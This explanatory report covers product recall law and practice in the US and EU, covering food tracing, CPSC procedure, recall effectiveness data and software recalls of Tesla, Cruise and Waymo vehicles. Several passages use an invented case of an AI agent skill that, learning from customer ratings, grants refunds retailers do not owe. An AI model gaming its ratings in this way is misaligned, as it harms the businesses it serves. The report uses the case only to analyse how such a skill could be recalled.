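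Tracing is hardest in distribution centres. A pallet may arrive with several lots on it, and the lots mix when workers put the cases into a "pick slot", a storage space from which they fill orders. Some centres told the FDA that they would have to scan every case to know which lot went to which shop, and that this might cost too much. The objection has some legal weight, because the 2011 act behind the rule does not allow the FDA to require tracking of individual cases. Food Safety Magazine reports that Section 780 refers to this limit in its request for flexibilities.

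Many centres currently infer the lot from the order in which cases arrived and the order in which staff are trained to pick them. They told the FDA that this is fairly accurate but would always produce some errors. A smaller problem is that when a centre opens a case to send a shop only a few items, the lot code usually stays behind on the box. Another is that a supermarket kitchen needs no transformation records for sushi it makes for its own customers, but does need them for the trays it sends to a nearby branch.

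One proposal would let a distribution centre report a range of lots that a delivery might contain. Another would let it report the lots it believes it sent, plus others it might have sent. In the FDA's example, a centre infers that it shipped ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7, and adds that the delivery might also include lots 4 and 8. Investigators would then have to check five lots instead of the three that exact records would leave.

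How much this matters depends on where the lots come from. If all five have the same packer, the trace still leads to the right company, and the main drawback is a somewhat larger recall. If they come from five packers, the records are nearly as limited as one-step records. The FDA has asked companies whether it could limit a range to lots from a single source. That limit would preserve most of the benefit.

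Consumer groups and distributors disagree about whether to loosen the requirement. In a letter to congressional leaders, the Safe Food Coalition (2026), an alliance of consumer groups, called lot codes the "linchpin" of the system and pointed out that Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart had already set up tracing programmes in anticipation of the rule. These programmes show that large retailers can do much of the required tracing, but they are weaker evidence about small distributors. The International Foodservice Distributors Association (IFDA) praised the funding act and called the flexibilities essential.

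As of early December 2026, the FDA still intends to follow Congress's instruction not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. In June, the White House budget office was reviewing both the FDA's own regulation to set that date and a policy on enforcement for small shops and restaurants. *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026) reported in October on new draft guidance that would reduce the duties of some food businesses. The FDA scheduled another public meeting on lot tracking for 6 November and set 6 December as the deadline for written comments, according to *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* (Marler, 2026).

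Congress may change the law again within days. The government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and the next funding act might not repeat Section 780. If it doesn't, the 2028 date will depend on the FDA's own regulation, and the agency will no longer have to find ways to relax the lot-code requirement.

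## Who can order a recall, and what must it include?

Once a company has traced a dangerous product to its buyers, it can begin a recall. Authorities in the United States and the EU can order one, but most recalls follow a plan that the company has agreed to. The US procedure for household goods is a good example because the rules set out each step in detail.

### Reporting the hazard

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods, from toys to off-road vehicles. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to inform the agency "immediately" when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury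 or death.

Since CPSC (1974) issued its first detailed rules, "immediately" has meant within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* also normally allows at most five working days for information to reach the person in the company responsible for reporting. If an engineer at a toaster maker reads a complaint about a fire on a Monday, and every step takes as long as the rules normally allow, the company must report a little over three weeks later.

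The duty to report applies even if the product has hurt nobody. Reporting is not an admission, and a company may deny in its report that the product is defective. Reporting late can lead to civil penalties and, in some cases, criminal ones. CPSC staff therefore advise companies to report when in doubt.

The first report identifies the product, its maker and the danger. A full report follows, with copies or a summary of the complaints and the number of units held by the manufacturer, distributors, shops and consumers. If the agency asks, the company must also supply buyers' names and addresses. In the invented refund case, the equivalent of the unit count would be the number of retailers that can access the skill, have loaded it or have other skills written from it. But Section 15(b) would not require a report on that skill, because it covers risks of injury and the skill only loses retailers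 money. A reporting duty for learned skills would need a wider definition of harm.

A recall can take years even when someone reports an injury promptly. The Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024) describes a woman whose juicer broke apart in May 2021 and cut her stomach. She told the CPSC within days, but the company did not recall the 469,000 juicers sold in the United States until June 2023. By then the juicer had drawn 261 complaints, 47 of them about injuries.

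### Agreeing a plan

CPSC staff next make a "preliminary determination" of whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, covered 131 cases from 2016 to 2019. Staff took more than three months to make this determination in 78 of them and more than a year in six. Staff then negotiate a corrective action plan with the company.

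Title 16, section 1115.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists what such a plan should contain. The plan describes the product, the danger and, if the company knows it, the cause. It sets out how the company will warn people, with copies of the notices, and how owners should handle the product in the meantime. The company must choose between repair, replacement and refund, and explain what it will do with returned goods. The plan gives numbers, locations and a timetable for units still in warehouses and shops, and explains how the company will prevent the problem from recurring.

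In the plan, the company agrees to let the CPSC monitor the work, publicise the terms and see customer lists. The company may also state that it does not admit to any hazard. Its representatives sign the plan, but it is not legally binding. If the agency wants a binding promise, it can negotiate a consent order instead, and a company that breaks one can face penalties. Even under an ordinary plan, GAO notes, it is an offence to sell a product that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

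Companies that want to recall a product quickly can use the Fast Track programme, which dates from 1995. They must stop selling the product at once and have a plan ready to carry out within 20 working days. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, the plan must include a full refund or a tested repair or replacement, a joint news release, a notice on the company's homepage, posters for shops and letters to everyone in the distribution chain. In return, CPSC staff make no preliminary determination that the product is hazardous.

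Stopping sales of a harmful skill would be easier than remedying it, because the skill library's provider could block the skill immediately while it works out a remedy for agents that have already loaded it.

### Telling owners and putting things right

The CPSC's rules for recalls that it orders describe a direct notice to each known buyer as the most effective kind. Companies should use any contact details they have, including those collected for a warranty or a loyalty scheme. In 2013 the agency proposed guidelines for notices in voluntary recalls too. Tenenbaum, in *Joint Statement of Chairman Tenenbaum*, supported the proposal and pointed out that the agency and the company also negotiated over publicising the terms of a plan. The agency never completed that rule, so companies can still negotiate what the public will read.

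US carmakers have less freedom. They must write to the registered owner of every affected vehicle, normally within 60 days of notifying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The letter must explain the defect, the danger and how to get the vehicle fixed. If the parts are not ready, the company must still send a warning, then write again when they are. The remedy is free for vehicles first sold within the past 15 years. The manufacturer may offer repair, replacement or a refund reduced for depreciation, and usually chooses repair.

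The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) requires companies to directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, without undue delay. If they cannot reach everyone, they must also publish the notice through other channels, such as their website, social media and shops. Each recall notice must have the headline "Product safety recall", a picture of the product, its batch or serial number, a description of the danger and an instruction to stop using it immediately.

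The regulation also prohibits language that could make the danger seem smaller, including the words "voluntary" and "precautionary" and any statement that nobody has reported an accident. This applies even if the company started the recall itself. Consumers can normally choose from at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A company may offer only one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. If it then fails to repair or replace the product within a reasonable time, the consumer can get a refund.

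Food recalls are mainly about getting people to throw the food away or return it, and the FDA's rules do not guarantee them their money back. The agency assigns each recall to one of three classes, often after it has begun:

| Class | Danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Cheese contaminated with Listeria |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Food with a contaminant that may cause a brief illness |
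| III | Harm is unlikely | A minor labelling fault |

The class shows shops and the public how urgent the recall is and helps determine how thoroughly the company and the FDA check that the food has been removed from sale. The CPSC has a similar scale from A to D.

A provider of agents could probably follow the strictest of these notice rules at little cost. In the invented case, it could write to all 110 retailers it hosts, and to the 10 self-hosted retailers if it kept a record of who downloaded the skill. It is harder to say what counts as a repair when agents have already written further skills from the harmful one.

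### Reporting progress and closing the case

Under a typical CPSC plan, the company reports every month how many units it has repaired, replaced or refunded, and how many people have contacted it. CPSC staff also make their own checks, such as visiting shops to see whether the product is still on the shelves. They close the case when they decide the company has done enough.

GAO found serious gaps in the monitoring of recalls. A quarter of companies sent in fewer than half of the monthly reports they owed. In one case, the agency received no reports from June 2018 until a single one arrived covering the period through April 2019. Staff assigned 70 checks to one recall and 11 to another with the same hazard class and similar numbers of products and injuries. The main measure of success is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that people had repaired, replaced or refunded.

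### What happens if a company refuses?

The CPSC can order a recall only after giving the company and other interested parties the opportunity for a formal hearing. Its staff file a complaint, both sides present evidence, and the commissioners decide whether the product presents a substantial hazard. If so, they can order the company to stop distribution, warn the public and provide a remedy. Since 2008 the agency, rather than the company, has chosen the remedy in such an order. The company can challenge the order in federal court.

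The product can stay on sale throughout this process unless a court stops the sale. The CPSC can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts up to 30 days at a time, or go directly to court if the danger is imminent. It can also publish a warning without the company's agreement. It rarely did so until 2019 but has since issued many, particularly about goods from foreign online sellers.

From 2010 to 2020 the agency started only six cases to force a recall, but it obtained 131 voluntary corrective actions for product defects in four of those years. According to GAO, most of the six cases took more than a year and one took almost seven. These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage of negotiation, because companies resist hardest in the cases that reach a hearing, but a year is still a long time to leave a dangerous product on sale.

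The FDA has a much quicker procedure for food. Since 2011 it has been able to order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food and must offer a hearing within two days. The head of the agency can then order the recall.

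The FDA began this process twice in 2013, over pet treats and a dietary supplement, and both companies agreed to recall their products before it issued an order. The FDA issued its first order in April 2018, against a company that refused to recall Salmonella-contaminated kratom, a herbal product. Companies carry out hundreds of voluntary food recalls every year. The FDA may use this power so rarely because the process is quick, and a company that expects to lose within days gains little by refusing.

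| Product | Deadline for the first report | Who chooses the remedy | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US household goods | 24 hours after the company has reportable information | Company and CPSC by agreement; CPSC if it orders the recall | Hearing and order, often after more than a year; court if danger is imminent |
| US food | Generally 24 hours after the company finds a probable serious danger | No guaranteed refund | Order to stop distribution, hearing within two days, recall order |
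| US vehicles | Five working days after the company identifies a safety defect | Manufacturer | NHTSA can order a recall; the company can contest it in court |
| EU consumer goods | Immediately | Usually the consumer | A national authority can order a recall |

### The case for and against negotiation

Agencies have good reasons to prefer an agreed recall. The company knows how the product works, has the customer lists and can design a repair. An agreed recall can also start within weeks and leaves the agency's small staff free for other cases. Such a recall is called "voluntary" because nobody has ordered it, but companies still face pressure to agree. If they delay, more people may be injured and sue them, the agency may fine them for reporting late, and a public warning may damage their reputation more than a recall would.

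The main drawback is that a company can slow the process down while the public knows nothing. In the United States, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act makes this easier by generally barring the CPSC from disclosing what a company has reported under section 15(b). The CPSC may disclose it if it has filed a complaint against the company, accepted a corrective action plan, obtained the company's consent or published a finding that public health and safety require disclosure. The CPSC must normally give a manufacturer at least 15 days to comment before publishing other information that identifies the company, and the company can sue to stop publication.

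One example is the Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper from Fisher-Price. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, reconstructs the case from internal documents. In February 2018 Fisher-Price told the CPSC that it knew of 14 deaths but denied that the product was defective. The agency already knew of 17. In April the company presented an analysis in which its sleeper appeared safer than a cot. CPSC staff disagreed with the analysis but thought they had too little evidence of their own, so they commissioned a study.

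In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers, but it did not name the Rock 'n Play or its maker, Fisher-Price, so parents who owned one had no way of knowing it was the product behind the deaths. Early in 2019 the agency accidentally sent unredacted data to Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, which linked the sleeper to at least 29 deaths and asked for comment on 1 April. That day, the agency sent Fisher-Price a draft warning and gave it 24 hours to respond.

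Fisher-Price tried to remove the advice to stop using the sleeper at three months of age. It also offered a recall that would give owners only a new warning label. The CPSC rejected both. During the final negotiations, the company asked for the plan to emphasise that the agency had not found a substantial hazard, and the agency refused. On 5 April 2019, almost 14 months after the company's report, the CPSC published a warning that named the product. It announced the recall a week later. By then Fisher-Price had sold 4.7 million sleepers.

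Section 6(b), which the staff report blames for much of the delay, does not explain all of it. The CPSC could have published a health and safety finding earlier if it had been confident enough in its evidence. When it wanted to act quickly, it shortened the comment period from 15 days to one. The study's early results and reports of further deaths also contributed to the decision in April. But the secrecy rules made it easier to wait, and without the accidental disclosure the agency might well have waited longer.

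Supporters of section 6(b) can argue that early reports are often incomplete, that a false alarm can ruin a sound product, and that companies will report sooner if they can do so in confidence. One CPSC commissioner also told GAO of a concern that the agency could use public warnings to embarrass a company or pressure it in negotiations. These concerns are reasonable, but other US safety agencies manage without such a rule. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, said his agency could push for the recall of millions of dangerous Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew.

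 The House Committee on Oversight and Reform quotes his description of section 6(b) as "a dangerous anomaly among federal safety agencies."

### The CPSC in late 2026

How much a company concedes in negotiations depends partly on whether it believes the CPSC could force a recall. The agency still has the legal powers described above, but President Trump removed three of its commissioners in May 2025. According to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026), an appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, and a judge closed the case on 30 November. The judge also cited a June Supreme Court ruling that allowed the president to dismiss members of another commission at will.

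For a time the CPSC had too few commissioners for a quorum, the minimum number needed for formal decisions. It regained a quorum on 8 September, when a second new member took office, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). This matters because the commissioners decide whether to order a recall, and also vote on voluntary plans for the most serious hazards.

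Former CPSC staff fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). In October, however, CPSC announced that its independent Inspector General had recognised progress in management and accountability. Even with better management, the agency may still lack the staff to take a company that resists a recall through a hearing that lasts more than a year.

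## How well do recalls work?

Companies recover most recalled goods that are still in warehouses and shops, but few that people have already taken home. The main US figures come from CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), the transcript of a meeting with companies and consumer groups. Agency staff had analysed 865 closed product-defect cases and found that companies had corrected about 65% of all units, but only about 6% of the units that consumers had.

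The consumer rate varied greatly with how companies contacted owners. It was about 50% when a company could write to, phone or email all or nearly all of its buyers, and about 6% when it relied on a press release. Since 6% is also the average for all consumers, the recalls with direct notice must have covered a small share of the units.

The agency's documents give different periods for the figures. Carol Cave, the official who presented them, said they covered fiscal years 2013 to 2016. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives 2014 to 2016 for the same 865 cases, and repeats the 65% but neither of the consumer figures. Cave's dates are probably right, because she also described a recall from fiscal 2013 that had distorted one of the results.

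Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a child safety group, objected at the workshop that recalls with a poor response tend to stay open, so a sample of closed cases may favour the successful ones. Cave replied that the agency would eventually close those cases and count them then, but agreed that some troubled recalls from the period were probably missing. The true rates may therefore have been somewhat lower.

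### What the overall rate hides

Suppose a company recalls 100,000 heaters. Sellers still have 60,000 of them, and the company recovers 95% of those, or 57,000. Consumers have the other 40,000, and the company recovers 6% of those, or 2,400. Its overall correction rate is 59.4%, although it has not recovered 37,600 of the 40,000 heaters that consumers had.

If the company had acted sooner, when sellers still had 90,000 of the heaters, the same two recovery rates would have produced an overall rate of 86.1%. Acting sooner helps because fewer people ever own the heater, but the higher overall rate would not mean that owners had responded better.

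The consumer rate can also mislead, because it rises when the company leaves out products that owners threw away before the recall. Suppose owners had thrown away half of their 40,000 heaters. If the company still recovers 2,400 of the remaining 20,000, the consumer rate is 12% instead of 6%, even though the recall recovered no more heaters.

A provider could make a recall of a learned skill look good in the same way. In the invented refund case, suppose the provider blocks the skill in its library and deletes the file from all the agents it hosts, while the 10 self-hosted retailers do nothing. If it counts all 400 retailers, it can report that 97.5% are free of the skill. Among the 120 that had loaded it, the rate is 91.7%. But at 27 of the hosted retailers, the agent still has skills it wrote from the harmful one. If those retailers are no longer counted as free of the skill, the rate drops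 to 69.2%.

### Owners who act without telling the company

In *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), CPSC staff tried to account for products that were no longer in use. They studied 32 recalls of cribs and strollers from fiscal years 2010 and 2011, which covered more than 13 million units. They assumed that families need a crib for about two years and a stroller for about three, and that families pass on or sell roughly a third of them. The staff estimated that only 6.3 million units were still in use when the recalls began.

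The average correction rate was 15% of units sold and 20% of units still in use. Halving the number of units should have roughly doubled the rate, as in the heater example, but it rose less, apparently because the staff averaged the rates of the separate recalls, which gave small recalls as much weight as large ones. Even the 20% leaves out parents who responded by getting rid of the crib themselves.

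A much older survey gives an idea of how many such people there can be. In 1980, a CPSC task force reported on recalls of hair dryers lined with asbestos. According to Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review for the agency, 85% of people with a hair dryer had heard about the asbestos. Of those, 44% checked their own dryer, and about a fifth of the people who checked found asbestos. Of the people who found it, 85% (27 people) stopped using the dryer. Only five of the 27 claimed the remedy, nine threw the dryer away, and 13 put it aside.

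If asbestos was equally common in the dryers that nobody checked, about 32% of all owners of an affected dryer stopped using it (0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85), and about 6% claimed the remedy. A company reporting a 6% correction rate would have missed four-fifths of the people it had protected. On the same assumption, about two-thirds of the dangerous dryers stayed in use, mostly because their owners never checked. These shares are only a rough guide because the sample is tiny and people may have exaggerated how careful they were.

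Charles Samuels, of the law firm Mintz Levin, told the workshop that the CPSC had been using the wrong measure since the 1970s. He thought it should estimate how many products people still use, then how many of those remain dangerous. GAO made a milder version of this criticism in 2020, using the example of a fast-food meal toy, which a parent who hears of the recall will probably throw away. GAO recommended that the CPSC explore additional measures, such as the number of owners a company has contacted directly or the number who have engaged with a post about the recall.

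These would be easy to collect, but they measure only whether people heard about a recall, not whether they acted on it. A short survey of owners, like the one on hair dryers, would better estimate the remaining danger.

Correction rates can also overstate how many products were fixed. When the remedy is a repair kit, companies know how many owners asked for one but not how many installed it. All 32 crib and stroller recalls told owners to contact the company for a kit, so some of the cribs counted as corrected may never have been repaired.

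### Children's products and vehicles

More recent figures come from Kids in Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024). The group asked the CPSC for companies' progress reports on 96 children's product recalls from 2022. Only 34 sets of reports contained at least nine months of usable data. In those recalls, companies had corrected an average of 22% of the units that consumers had. The report gives the overall rate as 46% in one place and 43% in another.

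The 22% is hard to compare with the CPSC's 6%. The CPSC's figures seem to count units, since a single recall of 1.6 million items lowered the rate for its price band from 33% to 15%. Kids in Danger seems to have averaged the rates of individual recalls instead, which ranged from 0% to 100%, so a recall of just 84 baby mirrors in its sample would count as much as any other.

The largest recalls were also missing. The agency withheld the data for 23 of the 96 under the secrecy rule in section 6(b), including the recall of 2.2 million MamaRoo baby rockers. These 23 recalls were on average 4.7 times as large as those with usable data. Earlier studies found that large recalls tend to go badly, so the true average may well be below 22%. But Kids in Danger is too pessimistic when it concludes that the other 78% of products remain with consumers, because some families will have thrown theirs away.

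Car recalls work far better than recalls of household goods once the products have reached their owners. The GAO reported in 2011 that carmakers had repaired about 65% of recalled US vehicles on average, and most of those vehicles were already on the road. The CPSC's overall rate for household goods is also about 65%, but the rate for goods already in consumers' hands is only 6%. Much of the difference could be because cars are expensive, because the repair is usually free, or because the manufacturer can trace the owner.

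Child car seats are cheaper and nobody has to register them, and their repair rates are closer to those of other children's products. In 1993, US rules began requiring a postage-paid registration card with every new seat. An NHTSA study cited by CPSC found that the share of seats registered rose from 3% to an average of 27% for 1996 to 2000. The repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%.

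### What makes owners respond?

The child seat figures are the closest to an experiment in this literature, because the government changed one rule for every manufacturer and researchers compared recalls before and after. If the cards caused the whole rise, about one in three of the newly registered owners got a repair they would otherwise have missed. But there was no comparison group, and parents may have become more careful about car seats for other reasons during those years.

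The gap between 50% with direct notice and 6% with a press release is a correlation, and it probably overstates the effect of direct notice, because companies that know all their buyers tend to sell different products from companies that don't. For example, two of the recalls in the CPSC's analysis concerned personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. The companies had contact details for the owners, about 200,000 in each case, and the response was very high. But those owners also had an unusually strong reason to act, since their lives might depend on the device.

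A 1981 survey suggests a smaller effect. Researchers working for a manufacturer asked 850 owners of gas water heaters whether they had checked their heater for a recalled part. Of those who had heard about the recall only through the media, 57% had checked, compared with 74% of those who had also received a letter. This comparison is fairer because both groups owned the same kind of product, although people who checked may have been more likely to remember the letter. Checking a heater also takes much less effort than having it repaired.

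Publicity alone reaches some owners. In the crib and stroller recalls, 15 companies reported no direct notices but still received more than 450,000 enquiries. Television programmes about a few of the recalls reached more than 50 million viewers.

The CPSC's researchers and others have also compared response by price, age and type of remedy:

| Factor | Finding | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
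| Price | CPSC: consumers had 4% of items under $20 corrected, and 32% of items at $10,000 or more | Buyers of expensive goods are also easier to trace |
| Age and lifespan | Heiden Associates: in a 1978 study of 97 recalls, response was very poor for products that last under two years or had been on sale for over five | Owners may already have thrown many of these products away |
| Choice of remedy | CPSC: response was higher when owners could choose between remedies | The agency had not yet checked for unusual cases |

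The economists Dennis Murphy and Paul Rubin separated some of these influences in a statistical study of about 100 recalls from the early 1980s. Their model predicted response well from a few facts about each recall, including the share of owners the company had notified directly, the time since it stopped distributing the product, and whether the remedy was a repair at home. This method is more reliable than comparing one factor at a time, but it cannot account for things nobody recorded, such as how much owners depended on the product.

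Murray (2024), in *Too Much to Recall*, examined 167 recalls from 2023 that offered refunds and found that 87 involved at least one unnecessary hurdle. Target, for instance, required people to return a recalled candle to get back as little as $3. By contrast, the maker of a $60 mini fridge accepted a photograph of the cut power cord. Such hurdles presumably put people off, but Murray did not compare response rates between easy and difficult recalls, so the size of the effect is unknown.

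In the CPSC's data, correction rates among both sellers and consumers were lower for recalls in which staff had found a substantial hazard than for Fast Track recalls. Fast Track recalls also start much sooner, which may explain the difference, so the data don't show that people care less about serious dangers. In a 1985 survey of 80 households in Houston, people said that the severity of the danger would affect whether they took part in a recall. But the recall was hypothetical, and people might not do what they said.

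Most of these obstacles are smaller for a provider of agents. It can delete a hosted skill itself, without waiting for retailers to send anything back or decide whether a refund is worth the trouble. But the 10 self-hosted retailers in the invented case are in much the same position as ordinary owners, because they have to notice the warning, check whether they have the skill and take the time to remove it.

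### When shops keep selling

An infant formula recall in 2025 shows how clearing shops of a recalled product can go wrong, even though it should be simpler than reaching families at home. The FDA learned on 6 November of a cluster of infant botulism, a rare illness that can paralyse a baby's breathing muscles. ByHeart, the manufacturer, began a recall two days later and on 11 November extended it to every lot it had made. From then on, shop staff had to remove every can of ByHeart formula and did not need to check lot codes.

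In a letter to the food industry, the FDA (2025) reported that federal, state and local inspectors made more than 4,000 checks and found the recalled formula on sale in over 175 shops across 36 states. One shop still had it more than three weeks after the recall began. Another sold it at a discount in a promotion that started five days after ByHeart extended the recall. In several cases, staff put cans that customers had returned back on the shelves.

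By these numbers, the failure rate was about 4%, but that rate may not hold for all shops, because inspectors may have gone first to places where they expected trouble and may have checked some shops more than once. Still, 175 shops is a lot for a product that can be a baby's only food.

The FDA's checks in this and other recalls point to several causes. Some shops had not heard about the recall, and some did not know which lots it covered. Others cleared the shelves but missed stock elsewhere, or kept accepting deliveries. A Target shop in New Hampshire sold the formula on 16 November despite an electronic block, according to Fortune (2025).

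On 12 December the FDA sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons. Three days later it announced that it had received no reports of the formula on shelves since 26 November. But it later acknowledged reports from as late as 18 January 2026, more than two months after the recall began.

It is unclear whether the leftover cans made anyone ill. According to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), the outbreak affected 48 infants, all of whom were hospitalized and none of whom died. The last illness began on 29 November, 18 days after ByHeart recalled all its formula. But symptoms can take several weeks to develop, so that baby may have drunk the formula before the recall, or from a can the family already had at home.

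When a provider blocks a skill in its library, the block may not work everywhere. An agent that still has its own copy could save the skill to the library again, so the provider would need to check for this after the recall, probably more than once.

### Do recalls prevent injuries?

Barb White of Target told the CPSC workshop that her company considers a recall effective if no further incidents occur. This measure is closer to the purpose of a recall than a correction rate is. But as Cowles pointed out, some companies recall a product before it has hurt anyone, and a recalled product can kill a child five or ten years later. A company that counted incidents for only a year could declare success too early.

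In three of the 865 cases that the CPSC analysed, deaths occurred after the recall was announced. The best-known example of deaths after a recall is the Rock 'n Play sleeper. Fisher-Price recalled it in April 2019 but gave refunds only to people who had bought it in the previous six months. Others got a voucher for another of its products, and few people returned their sleepers. Murray reports that at least eight more babies had died by the time the company announced the recall again in January 2023.

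Those deaths show that the recall left dangerous sleepers in use, and the vouchers may be one reason. The recall may still have prevented other deaths, because some families stopped using the sleeper. To estimate how many injuries a recall prevents, researchers need to know how many would have happened without it, and most household products have too few recorded accidents for that.

Cars are easier to study because accidents are common and the records identify the model. In *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (2011), the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva compared US accident data with recalls. They estimated that when a model's recall rate rose by 10%, its accidents fell by between 0.78% and 1.6%. The effect was larger for recalls of more hazardous defects, which suggests that the repairs caused the drop. An effect this size is plausible because most crashes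 result from driving rather than faulty parts.

Bae and Benítez-Silva also found that models with higher correction rates had fewer accidents in the years after a recall. This may be partly because careful owners are more likely to get a repair and to drive safely. But the finding is some evidence that the correction rate, despite its flaws, is worth raising.

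## Has software or learned behaviour been recalled before?

Carmakers have recalled driving software many times, usually by sending cars a wireless update. Almost every car gets the update, but in several cases the dangerous behaviour continued afterwards. Much of this software learned to drive from recorded data, so these are recalls of learned behaviour too. But it learned before release, and the company then installed the same version in every car.

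### How a way of driving came to count as a defect

A car can be defective under US law even if no part has broken. In 1966 Congress defined vehicle defects to include defects in performance as well as in construction, components or materials. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, applied this definition to automated driving in 2016 guidance. Under that guidance, software and later updates count as vehicle equipment, and a system may be defective if it does not protect against foreseeable driver mistakes.

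It was less clear whether a company had to announce a recall if it could fix every car remotely. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect emergency vehicle lights. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not filed a recall, and pointed out that a company must file one when it uses an update to reduce the danger from a safety defect. Car owners may now notice only a download, but the filing still matters because it records the fault, the number of cars and the remedy, and NHTSA can investigate again if the remedy fails.

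In February 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their test software could let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla had designed the software to do this. The company switched the feature off remotely. A year later it recalled about 363,000 cars because the same software could, for example, drive straight on from a turn-only lane.

Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023 extended the idea of a defect to how people used the system. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It later counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path, and linked them to 14 deaths. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the defect was that the system's controls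 "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but agreed to the recall to end the investigation.

A recall duty for learned skills would need a similarly broad definition. In the invented refund case, the agent learns from ratings as its provider intended, so a rule limited to malfunctions might not cover what it learned.

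### Cars without a driver

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how their software responded to crashes. A month earlier in San Francisco, a car with a human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the vehicle tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The update was designed to keep vehicles still after a similar crash. Cruise never restarted its commercial driverless service, so the new version had no large-scale test. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

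Waymo's recall over school buses is the best-documented example of a fault that appeared with a particular software version. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that stopped, or began to, and then drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles such as buses. This caused no trouble around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, cars sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus.

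Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had corrected software by 17 November. Meanwhile, NHTSA had opened an investigation after a news report of a single incident. The cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other incidents were highly likely to have occurred, according to its *PE25013 Open Resume*. One incident can justify investigating the whole fleet when every car runs the same software.

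In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and asked whether Waymo would file a recall for its fix. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, two weeks after the company had finished updating the cars. It is unclear whether Waymo would have filed one if NHTSA had not asked.

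| Recall | Units | What the software did | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2022 | 53,822 | Rolled through some stop signs | NHTSA raised it with Tesla |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Tried to pull over after hitting a person | A crash |
| Tesla, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | Did too little to keep drivers attentive | NHTSA investigated crashes |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Minor collisions and an NHTSA investigation |
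| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring, a news report and a school district |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | One incident with an empty car |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Waymo reviewed 13 incidents |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Eleven incidents |
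| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | A collision |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but a company with a good average record is still responsible for correcting specific faults. The same should apply when an agent handles most customers better than people do but gives some customers refunds they are not owed.

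### Remote updates reach almost every car

Tesla began sending out the Autopilot update on about the day it filed the recall. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the number of cars that had received it by the end of each quarter:

| End of | Cars remedied | Share of 2,031,220 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
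| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

The average completion rate for US vehicle recalls, most of which needed a visit to a workshop, was about 65% in 2011. The comparison isn't exact, because that average covers many makers and older cars, some of which had probably changed hands several times. Still, remote repair removes the main obstacle, getting owners to make an appointment. The remaining 23,728 Teslas probably include some that no longer exist, since the recall went back to cars built in 2012 and the company reported none as scrapped, stolen or exported.

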